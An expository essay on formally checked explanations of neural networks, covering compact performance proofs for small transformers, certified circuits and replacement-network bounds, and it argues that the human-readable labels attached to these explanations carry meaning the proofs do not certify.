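# Human Labels on Formally Checked Explanations of Neural Networks, and Whether They Let Persuasion Back In

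## Formal explanations and the names given to their parts

A formal explanation of a neural network is a description of how the network works, precise enough for a computer to prove or compute how closely it matches the network. It consists of mathematical objects such as matrices, directions and graphs. People who want to use the explanation also label these parts with ordinary words, such as "size" for a direction or "deception" for a feature. The computer's check does not cover these labels, which matters most when someone has to decide whether to trust a model and reads the labels without following the mathematics.

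### Networks as programs without variable names

A neural network is a long numerical calculation. Its weights are numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed; large language models have billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes afresh for every input. A transformer, the usual design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers, a vector, for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vectors that came in. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update at layer $k$ as

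$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k),$$

where the columns of $H$ are the token vectors.

These equations hold for a model that translates French and for one that writes malware, so they can't be used to find out what a particular model has learned to do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out by working back from the weights and activations to an algorithm that a person can follow. Chris Olah, a founder of the field, likened this to reverse engineering software in a 2022 essay (*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*). In his analogy, the weights are a compiled program and the activations are the computer's memory. Reverse engineers usually have no variable names, and they have to work out how the memory divides into variables and then what each variable stands for. Olah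 gives the example of the line `y = x + 5`, which is meaningless unless you know what `x` and `y` are.

A feature is the nearest thing a network has to a variable. It is roughly a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. Olah admits that a better definition is surprisingly hard to give. Defining features as properties that people can put into words excludes any that humans do not understand. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture like "car and cat" is as good a feature as "car". Researchers also cannot treat each neuron (one entry in a layer's list of activations) as one feature, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

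Reverse engineering a network therefore involves dividing it into parts and choosing labels for what those parts mean. Researchers can check much of the division mathematically.

### Why approval is a weak grade

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give reasons to distrust grading a labelled explanation, whether produced by a human or a machine, by asking an informed reader if it is convincing. Several teams have found that explanations which seemed plausible were incomplete, or were confabulations that matched nothing inside the model. In another case, two groups analysed the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

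Those were honest mistakes, but optimisation makes the problem worse. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a school that teaches to the exam can raise its marks without raising what its pupils know. Similarly, readers' approval of an explanation tracks its correctness only as far as they can tell right from wrong. If a producer generates thousands of explanations and keeps, or trains on, the ones readers like best, some will be chosen because they are right, and others because they are fluent, confirm what readers already believed, or give a murky component a vivid name. Where the true account is messy and a false one is neat, selection by approval probably favours the false one. The producer can therefore learn to convince readers without learning to be right, even if it has no intention to deceive.

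Replacing the human reader with an automatic score does not solve this by itself. Jason Gross complained in a seminar talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, that existing scores are too easy to game in the same way. They measure faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and the explanation "I ran the model" is perfectly faithful but useless for most purposes. Scores that reward simplicity can also fail. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a toy network whose true workings the experimenters knew. A second network, trained to imitate the first in a more readable form, replaced its multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The outputs still matched, but the replacement hid the actual pathway. The usual penalty for using too many features had encouraged this replacement.

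### Grading by proof

Gross came to interpretability from software verification, where he had worked on proofs about the encryption code behind HTTPS. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he began his case for proofs by contrasting them with neuron labels. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write and score a short description of every neuron in the older model GPT-2. OpenAI released the full set and called the explanations imperfect. Gross thought the work was cool, but asked how far anyone should trust that the neurons do what their labels describe. His doubt was reasonable, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these descriptions and found high error rates even among the most confident.

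If the system had produced a proof about the model's performance, Gross argued, one could grade its understanding by how short the proof was and how tight the bound. He wanted a target that a powerful optimiser could not game. The theorems he has in mind take the form

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(x, M(x))] > b,$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ an input drawn from some chosen distribution, $f$ a score (say, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one) and $b$ the bound. The proof has two parts. One shows that a certain computation $C$, applied to any weights whatever, returns a valid bound on the performance of the model with those weights. The other is a record of running $C$ on this particular model and getting $b$.

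A bound can always be proved by running the model on every possible input and counting the correct answers. The bound is then exact, but the proof is enormous, and each extra token of input multiplies its length by the size of the vocabulary. Checking fewer inputs shortens the proof but loosens the bound, so running a perfectly accurate model on half of the inputs proves only that its accuracy is at least 50%. To improve on that trade-off, a proof has to use something about how the network works. If it can show with little computation that the network treats two capitalisations of a word alike, it needs to check only one of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on which Gross was lead author, tested this idea on very small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. It found preliminary evidence that understanding the network shortens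 proofs, and that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade how faithful an interpretation is. Gross also told Filan that whenever he got stuck compressing a proof, he would look closely and find that he had not understood that part of the network.

Gross said that current interpretability work is "horrible" if judged purely by this grade, though he thinks the field is doing decently at discovering structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but add that nobody yet knows how to use them to get informative bounds for much larger models.

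A formal proof is hard to game because of how it is checked. A proof checker, such as the one inside the proof assistant Lean, is a program that confirms that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The rules depend only on how the symbols are defined and combined, so eloquent wording or a persuasive name cannot make an invalid proof pass. If a quantity in a valid proof is named `largest`, it can be renamed `smallest` or `q17` throughout, and the proof will still pass as long as the new name was not already in use. The validity of a proof is therefore no evidence that the names in it are accurate.

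### Other forms of formal explanation

A certificate is the checked result that comes with a formal explanation. One kind is a proved performance bound, while other kinds certify something about the network's internals.

A causal abstraction pairs the network with a simpler algorithm and tests whether the two respond the same way when their internal values are changed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In the usual version, researchers assign groups of neurons to variables of the algorithm, and changing a group must have the same effect as changing its variable. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. Researchers give the network 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the neurons assigned to $s$ with the values they take when the first two inputs are 5 and 4. If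 the abstraction holds, the network should output 12. The test requires an alignment map, a function that translates the states of the neurons into values of $s$, but it doesn't require a descriptive name for $s$, such as "running total". The result depends heavily on which alignment maps are allowed.

A certified circuit is a claim about a part of the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that supposedly drives some behaviour, and researchers test it by fixing everything outside it at constant values and seeing whether the output survives. Normally they try this on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require it of every input in a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$:

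$$\| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \|_p \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ the circuit, $\alpha$ the constants and $\delta$ the permitted error. To prove it, they join the network and a copy of the circuit at a shared input and hand the pair to an existing verification tool. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the circuits found by sampling kept within the tolerance throughout the region around their test images. All of the certified ones did. They were slightly larger, at about 16 neurons against 13, and took ten minutes each to find where sampling took a third of a second. These are small vision networks, and current verifiers cannot yet cope with state-of-the-art models.

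The meaning of "certified" varies between papers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that its discovery method returns the same circuit after limited edits to the dataset, while Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend observations about attention on one input to a neighbourhood of inputs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verifies a circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2. The circuit has three connections and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The guarantee holds for 1,280 listed prompts and for a model that Somani modified for the purpose by removing its normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs. Somani states both limits, but a reader who sees only the phrase "verified quote-closing circuit" could easily miss them.

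Explanations depend most on labels when they use replacement networks. Since an MLP's neurons are polysemantic, researchers train a second network to replace part of the model, with many more units, called features, but only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and approximates its output. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, uses such replacements to draw graphs of what a language model computes on a given prompt. Features are typically labeled automatically, based on a summary of the inputs that activate them.

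All of this depends on how closely the stand-in imitates the original network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers who use a transcoder to trace which features influence which do not include a bound on the transcoder's error in their results. Ladner and Althoff do bound the stand-in's error. They prove layer by layer that it stays within some $\delta$ of the original for a whole set of inputs, including versions of a sentence with synonyms swapped in. They also show that the labels can be fragile. In their example, the most active features of a sentence describe culturing a pathogen, and a safety auditor reading them would block the request. After a small change of wording, the top features describe workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

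They measured the effect on five model families by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording, scoring the overlap from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap in the worst layer to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. Some of this change comes from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of these edits. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut its proved error by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 when the wording changed.

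A stand-in can also match a model closely without explaining it. In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) certifies stand-ins for whole transformer blocks and proves in Lean a theorem that adds up the blocks' errors into a bound for the full model. The measured errors on GPT-2 are around two parts in ten million. But the stand-ins in these experiments copy the originals' architecture and weights, so they are no easier to understand. Andric also distinguishes the theorem from the certificates, which record measurements that anyone can rerun on the tested prompts and guarantee nothing about other inputs.

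A person who wants to know what a model is doing will read the labels on its components, such as "running total", "quote-closing circuit" or "pathogen", rather than $\delta$. Proofs were meant to stop people from grading explanations by whether they are convincing. If people must still say what each component means, how much of that unchecked judgement, if any, has come back?

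## What is proved about a network that finds the largest of four numbers

The first compact proofs concern networks small enough that a reader can look for each phrase of the English explanation in the proof. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each number is one token, so there are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The transformers had different random starting points, and each was trained on less than 2.5% of the inputs. On average, they get 99.92% of all inputs right.

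### The network and its explanation in English

The network gives its answer at the last of the four positions. Its attention head assigns each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then averages what the tokens contribute to the output, using those weights. The last token also has a small direct effect that bypasses the head. If we leave out some minor terms for the positions, the whole network is

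$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, c(t_i) + d(t_4), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a(t_4,\,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{a(t_4,\,t_j)}},$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_4$ are the input numbers and $\ell$ is a list of 64 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the number with the highest score. The function $a$ determines the attention weights, $c$ is what a token contributes once the head attends to it, and $d$ is the direct effect. Multiplying out the weight matrices turns $a$ and $c$ into tables with 64 rows and 64 columns, which a person can look at.

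Gross and colleagues concluded from the tables that the network attends more to larger tokens and copies the tokens it attends to. The numbers support this well. The entries in the attention table hardly depend on the last token, and they rise by about 1.24 each time the attended number rises by one, so a number gets roughly 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The table is also nearly rank one, so each entry is close to a number for its row times a number for its column. Almost all of the table comes from one direction in the network's vectors, which they named the "size direction" and which is about 620 times as strong as the next. In the table for $c$, the highest score in each row belongs to the attended number itself, except in the rows for roughly the seven smallest numbers. Those rows affect the answer only when all four inputs are that small, in about 0.01% of cases.

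### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

The theorem for a trained network $M$ is

$$\Pr_{\mathbf t}\big[\arg\max_i M(\mathbf t)_i = \max_i t_i\big] \ \ge\ b,$$

with $\mathbf t$ drawn uniformly from all the possible inputs. In words, the network's answer equals the largest input at least a fraction $b$ of the time. As before, $C$ is the program that computes $b$ from the weights. Gross and colleagues use $Q$ for the general argument that its bounds are valid.

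Gross told Filan that they wrote $C$ in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and argued $Q$ with pen and paper, though a proof assistant could handle both. So the result depends on people having read $Q$ correctly and on the code for $C$ doing what it should. $Q$ is also about exact real numbers, while $C$ ran on a computer's rounded ones, a gap the paper leaves to future work. Neither gap involves labels, but "proved" means less here than it would for a theorem Lean had checked from end to end.

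$Q$ is short compared with a record of running $C$, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in $C$. They do not count the time they spent studying the network.

No explanation fits a trained network exactly, so the proof has to allow for the difference. Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt the network's performance most, which they call pessimal ablation. The usual test of a circuit fixes those parts at constant values, which is not enough for a guarantee. Pessimal ablation makes $b$ an underestimate, often a large one.

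### What each piece of understanding buys

They wrote 102 versions of $C$, which rely on different amounts of understanding. The table gives five, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks and operation counts rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | What it exploits about the network | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | One token decides the answer; order hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 |
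| Sub-cubic | Also: attention rises with the number and barely depends on the last token | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Low-rank attention | Also: one direction accounts for nearly all of the attention table | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | The same, with cheaper error estimates | $2^{21}$ | 0.283 |

The step from brute force to the cubic proof is by far the best trade-off. It cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The proof is called cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. In the input 12, 50, 3, 27, the two small numbers, 12 and 3, pull the output towards wrong answers. Their joint pull is a kind of weighted average of their separate pulls, so it can't be worse than the worse of the two. The proof therefore only has to check simpler inputs that still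 have 50 as the largest number and 27 in last place but contain at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 50, 12, 27 and 3, 50, 3, 27. If the network answers 50 on all of these, it also answers 50 on the original.

If the proof allowed any attention weights, the worst case would put no weight on 50 and the bound would be 0%, so $Q$ has to show that the real weights are limited enough for the shortcut to hold. The order of the numbers has little effect on this network, so $C$ can also assume the worst order without weakening the bound much. Gross told Filan that the only insight this step needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. That token is the largest, but the shortcut doesn't depend on knowing that.

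The cubic proof also works for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, it certifies 88.4% in under two minutes, while brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

To run in less than cubic time, $C$ must avoid going through every combination of largest number, last number and third number. The explanation that the network "attends more to larger tokens" makes this possible. If the other numbers are well below the largest, they get so little attention that it hardly matters which numbers they are, and $C$ can check one worst case for all of them. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, $C$ counts the input as a failure, which is one reason for the drop to 0.702.

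$C$ also saves work by bounding different parts of the network separately, and here understanding can make the bound tighter without making the proof longer. Suppose it needs the lowest value of a sum $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$ but can afford to vary only two of the variables at a time. The obvious bound is

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \ \ge\ \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z).$$

It is loose because $y$ can take one value in the first minimum and a different value in the second, which can never happen in the network. If $g$ barely depends on $z$, it helps to move its average over $z$, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first term:

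$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \ \ge\ \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] + \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)].$$

Both inequalities hold for any $f$ and $g$. The second gives a much tighter bound only if someone has correctly identified which quantities barely vary. In the sub-cubic proof, using it raises the certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 for about the same number of operations.

The size direction lets $C$ avoid multiplying out the attention table in full. This reduces the computation for large vocabularies, but not for a vocabulary of only 64 tokens. Gross and colleagues found no comparable way to bound the table for $c$, so even their shortest proofs multiply it out and inspect it. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the weights implement the copying. Copying is the least understood part of the explanation, although "copies" is probably its plainest word.

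### Length and tightness as grades

A proof's length and the tightness of its bound have to be judged together, because brute force always gives the tightest bound and a proof that the network's accuracy is at least zero is always the shortest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat tightness as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and length as a measure of its simplicity, and they point out that the method can grade explanations from any source.

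Across all 102 proof strategies, proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds, because they compress more and lose more in the process. The relationship reverses among proofs of the same kind. Proofs that treat a network's attention table as rank one certify more of the network's accuracy when the table is closer to rank one. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one accounts for about 41% of the variation between networks. This is decent evidence that bounds are tighter when an explanation fits better, though only for one feature of one toy task.

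A bound can also be loose because the proof overestimates how small errors combine. The attention table is a product of several matrices, each containing small errors that look random. In the real network, these errors mostly stay small. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude and the bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. If so, some good explanations will score badly under this method.

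### Where the words sit

"Computes the maximum" is the only phrase of the explanation that appears in the theorem, where it means the mathematical function $\max_i t_i$ and is claimed only for a stated fraction of inputs. Gross warned Filan against treating the phrase as an explanation. If a network finds the maximum perfectly and someone offers "now it computes max" as a compressed account, they have described what the network does but not how. The phrase also saves no work in a proof, since by itself it offers no way to confirm the claim except trying every input. A giant lookup table with the same accuracy would satisfy the same theorem.

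"Attends more to larger tokens" is part of the structure used in the sub-cubic proof, because the researchers can use it to decide which inputs to group together. It is neither part of the theorem nor an assumption. The lemmas behind the cubic proof hold for any attention function and any table of contributions, and the researchers substitute the network's actual numbers only afterwards.

The proof represents the "size direction" as a pair of vectors, with a bound on everything they leave out, and the word "size" appears only in the prose. It is a fair description, since the attention scores rise steadily with the number, but Gross told Filan that none of the proofs uses the fact that they rise roughly in a straight line. $C$ would have returned the same $b$ if the researchers had called it the "urgency direction".

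The word "copies" is also prose. $C$ reads the entries in the table and checks whether the right answer beats the others by enough. "Copies" is a convenient summary of those entries, but it is inaccurate in the rows for the smallest numbers, where some other number has the highest score.

Gross and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they compare their work with earlier interpretability research, writing that they "formally prove that a transformer implements an algorithm". Their theorems bound how often the output is right. The algorithm guided them to a short proof, and that proof's success is good evidence that the network implements the algorithm, but no theorem establishes this. The difference is an example of surplus content, which is anything a reader infers from the words that does not follow from the certificate.

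A wrong idea about the inside of the network cannot make the theorem false, since $Q$ covers every possible set of weights. If a researcher wrongly believed that the head attends to smaller numbers and designed $C$ around that belief, the worst-case assumptions would have to cover nearly everything the network does, and $C$ would return a true bound close to zero. The researcher could get a better bound by dropping the idea and checking more cases directly, but the proof would be longer. One of the actual strategies bounds the direct path too crudely and certifies an accuracy of 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, for networks that are right 99.92% of the time. That theorem is still correct. A false theorem would require a mistake in $Q$, the code or the arithmetic.

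### Rival explanations of the same networks

Only one explanation was available for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), which Gross co-authored, used compact proofs on a task for which two teams had published conflicting explanations.

The task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives another of the 120. Under this operation they form what mathematicians call a group, named $S_5$. The network has a single hidden layer. It receives two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and has to output their combination, $x \star y$. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

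Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and picks the answer whose matrix matches the product. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network uses cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up the group. One such block contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. On their account, each neuron outputs zero when the result falls in a certain block and otherwise adds to the scores of the answers outside it, so the network finds the right answer by elimination.

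Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices of a representation can shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. In the paper's main example, there are five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a collection a $\rho$-set, after the symbol $\rho$ for the representation. They found a neuron for each pair of vectors $b, b'$ in the set $\mathcal B$, and together these neurons give a candidate answer $z$ the score

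$$-\sum_{b,\,b' \in \mathcal B} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}\star z\star y^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For the right answer, $x^{-1}\star z\star y^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that changes nothing, so $\rho$ of it leaves $b'$ alone and the sum is over products $b^{\top}b'$. Those products are largest when $b=b'$, but the ReLU factor is then zero, so the right answer escapes the biggest penalties. The score depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through that one combination. An idealised network built this way therefore treats all 14,400 inputs alike, and one run is enough to check it.

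To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs called verifiers. A verifier receives the network's weights and a string $\pi$ that encodes the explanation. For the $\rho$-set account, $\pi$ labels each neuron with its representation and vectors. The verifier first checks that the vectors form a $\rho$-set and builds the idealised network from them. It then computes the right answer's lead over every other answer in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. It certifies an input if the lead is bigger than the possible difference.

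The bound has to be valid whatever $\pi$ contains. A verifier that trusted $\pi$ would be worthless, because anyone could write a high accuracy into it. The step that sorts neurons into $\rho$-sets was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times and kept the $\pi$ that gave the highest bound. That bound is still valid, because no $\pi$ can push it above the true accuracy.

They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The coset explanation certified 0% for all of them, and the representation explanation gave no useful bound either, because it leaves the ReLU step as a black box. The $\rho$-set explanation certified 50.4% on average, but this average is misleading because the bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force.

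When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation. Some had neurons that used different vectors $a$ where the explanation requires a single one, and some were missing pairs of vectors. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks without these defects. They say they discovered how incomplete their understanding was by failing to get bounds.

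The coset explanation got a zero even though every network Wu and colleagues examined had the coset pattern in its neurons, along with the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. A neuron's weights fit the $\rho$-set description exactly when they have both patterns. Both earlier teams had seen something real in single neurons, but gave the whole network a name that those observations didn't support. Wu and colleagues also caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to use their judgement to turn the informal explanation into a verifier. They may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they did this for cosets. A bad translation, however, can only make an explanation look worse than it is.

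Experiments had not settled whether the coset account was correct. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways, such as swapping the two inputs' embeddings or flipping the signs of both, and the results agreed with the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. The coset account cannot be true there, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no smaller groups inside it from which to form useful cosets. The results were still similar. Swapping the embeddings cut accuracy to about 4%, compared with 1% in the original experiment, and flipping both signs did no damage in either case. Passing these tests was therefore poor evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have counted against it.

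### From toy networks towards language models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), by Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross, describes two earlier partial explanations of networks that add modulo a fixed number. One team found an intuitive algorithm but left the MLP as a black box, and another described the MLP by running it on every input, which compresses nothing. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP's neurons approximate an integral, as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin boxes. This let them bound the MLP's error in time proportional to the MLP's size. Gross told Filan that the bounds are not very tight, because they still don't know why the particular boxes the network uses give such a good approximation.

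People wrote all of these proofs by hand for a single task, which would be hopeless for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The recipe treats the reconstruction as the explanation and bounds how far the real activations can stray from it, layer by layer:

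$$\varepsilon_l \ \le\ K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \big\| f_l(W_{l-1}u) - W_l u \big\|.$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound at layer $l$, $u$ lists how active each feature is, $W_l$ turns the features into that layer's activations, $f_l$ is the real layer, and $K_l$ is the most the layer can magnify a difference. The last term measures how badly the reconstruction of one layer predicts the next. The bound doesn't depend on descriptions of the features, so it is the same whether a feature has a good label, a bad one or none.

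Much of the error comes from interactions between features, because the lower-compute version of the calculation treats each neuron as if it responded to one feature at a time. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron made up, on average, only 30% of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The method now gives informative bounds for a single MLP layer, but for a whole model the errors are still large enough to make the bounds vacuous.

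## What a label says beyond the theorem

People and models attach labels to any component of a formal explanation, from a single direction to a whole circuit. The proofs so far would still hold if the labels were changed, so anything a reader learns from a label must come from outside the proofs. How much a reader learns this way depends on the kind of label.

### Kinds of label

Some labels identify something without describing it. "Head 7.11", in Somani's model, is exact. It gives only a layer number and a head number, and nobody would infer from it what the head does. An invented word can work the same way if it comes with a definition. Wu and colleagues made up the term "$\rho$-set", so readers have only the definition to go by.

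A functional label, such as "outputs the larger input", describes what comes out for what goes in. Its exact version is an equation between the component and a reference program $P$ over a stated set of inputs $D$:

$$d(C,x) = P(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in D.$$

Such equations exist for small circuits. In Somani's quote-closing result, $D$ is the list of 1,280 prompts and $d(C,x)$ is whichever of the two quotation marks the circuit $C$ scores higher. The equation does not cover any other token, so the circuit could score an unrelated word above both marks and still satisfy it.

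A causal-role label, such as "decides which token is copied", describes what a component contributes to the rest of the network. Stated exactly, it is a claim about interventions, of the kind that causal abstraction is used to test. But there are several reasonable tests, and a component can pass some and fail others.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran four such tests on attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In one case, clock arithmetic in the model Qwen, removing five selected heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for other kinds of question. A simple readout could recover information about the task from the heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. On this evidence, many researchers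 would say that this head selects addition or subtraction.

If the head carries "add", moving its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. This did make the addition answer about 3.4 times as likely, but activity from another subtraction prompt made it about 3.8 times as likely, so the head was carrying something broader than "add". Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and no head cleanly transferred its operation. The method did detect transferable states in some control experiments, but those differed from the main setting. Such a state may still exist in components that Quirke did not test.

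The word "necessary" raises a similar problem in Somani's model. Every connection in the verified circuit is provably necessary, since cutting any one changes the answer on 640 of the 1,280 prompts. But before Somani installed the programs, the full model still answered 1,256 of the prompts correctly when both heads originally selected for quote closing were removed, because it had another route to the answer. The label "the head that closes quotes" is therefore accurate for the circuit but misleading for the full model.

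A content label names the property a component represents, such as size or deception. There is no agreed exact definition of "represents". It could mean that the component is active exactly when the property is present, that a readout can recover the property from the component, or that later parts of the network use the component as a signal of that property. The size direction meets or nearly meets all three conditions. The summaries used to label a language model's features draw on only a sample of the evidence for the first condition.

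Certificates for replacement networks do not fill this gap, since they only bound a numerical error. Ladner and Althoff also warn against relying on feature stability alone. They imagine a replacement network that has the same safe-looking features active for every input. Rewording the input would never change those features, so the network would get a perfect stability score even if the original model were unsafe.

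Evaluative labels such as "harmless" add a judgment to the theorem. An exact version of "harmless" would need a criterion of harm and, for most criteria, facts about the world outside the network. The same instructions for culturing a pathogen can help a vaccine laboratory or a poisoner. One can prove narrow substitutes, for example that a filter blocks every string on a given list, but no general exact version exists.

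### Surplus content

Let $T$ be the theorem, $L$ the label and $K$ the reader's background knowledge. The surplus content of the label is

$$S(L;T,K) = \{\varphi : K \cup \{L\} \vdash \varphi \ \text{ and } \ K \cup \{T\} \nvdash \varphi\},$$

which is the set of statements $\varphi$ that follow from the label and the background knowledge, but not from the theorem and the background knowledge. Surplus content can be true. The certificate just doesn't support it. Nothing follows strictly from an ordinary phrase until the reader settles on a definite reading of it, so a vague label has a different surplus under each reading.

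Suppose a network is labeled "computes the maximum", and the cubic proof certifies that it is correct on at least 95.31% of lists, the average accuracy that proof certified. Some of what the label suggests follows from this theorem. For example, reversing a list doesn't change its largest number. The network gives a wrong answer for at most 4.69% of lists, and for at most 4.69% when they are reversed, so it must give the same answer in both directions for at least 90.62% of lists. Someone who takes the label literally will expect 100%, and the difference of 9.38 percentage points is surplus.

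The theorem leaves about 787,000 of the 16,777,216 possible inputs uncertified. A typical network in the experiment gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong, so most of what the label adds here happens to be true. But the theorem would also hold for a much worse network. A network could fail on all $29^4 = 707{,}281$ lists in which no number is above 28 and still reach 0.9531, so someone who wanted to use it on small numbers would have no guarantee.

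The label also suggests that the network handles inputs the theorem doesn't cover. A list of any length has a maximum, but this network has only four input positions, and Gross and colleagues trained separate networks for other lengths. The theorem also doesn't cover the number 64, for which the network has no token. The word "computes" may lead a programmer to imagine a loop that goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. The network has no such loop, and the theorem doesn't identify which part of the network computes the maximum.

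The surplus depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who knows that the network has only four positions won't infer anything about a fifth number, and someone who has already tested every input has little left to infer about accuracy. People who know less about the network will therefore often read more into its label. But knowledge can also add to the surplus, since only someone who knows how programmers find a maximum would imagine the loop.

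### Wishful mnemonics

McDermott (1976) described this problem in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, where he complained about researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a blog post about the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, says they name what you would like the program to do rather than what it does, and notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he criticized.

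McDermott objected that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he should be showing. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes McDermott's remedy, which is to call the loop G0034 and see whether the researcher can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

He suggested the same test for programs that stored knowledge as links between words. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If you rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the entry looks much less impressive. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) replaces every word, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell what that was about. The essay concludes that suggestive names "don't grow back" once you delete them.

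Sometimes a name loses its extra meaning through use. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes McDermott's remark that "GPS" had by then become a colourless term for a rather stupid puzzle-solving program, although the full name, General Problem Solver, had caused a lot of needless excitement.

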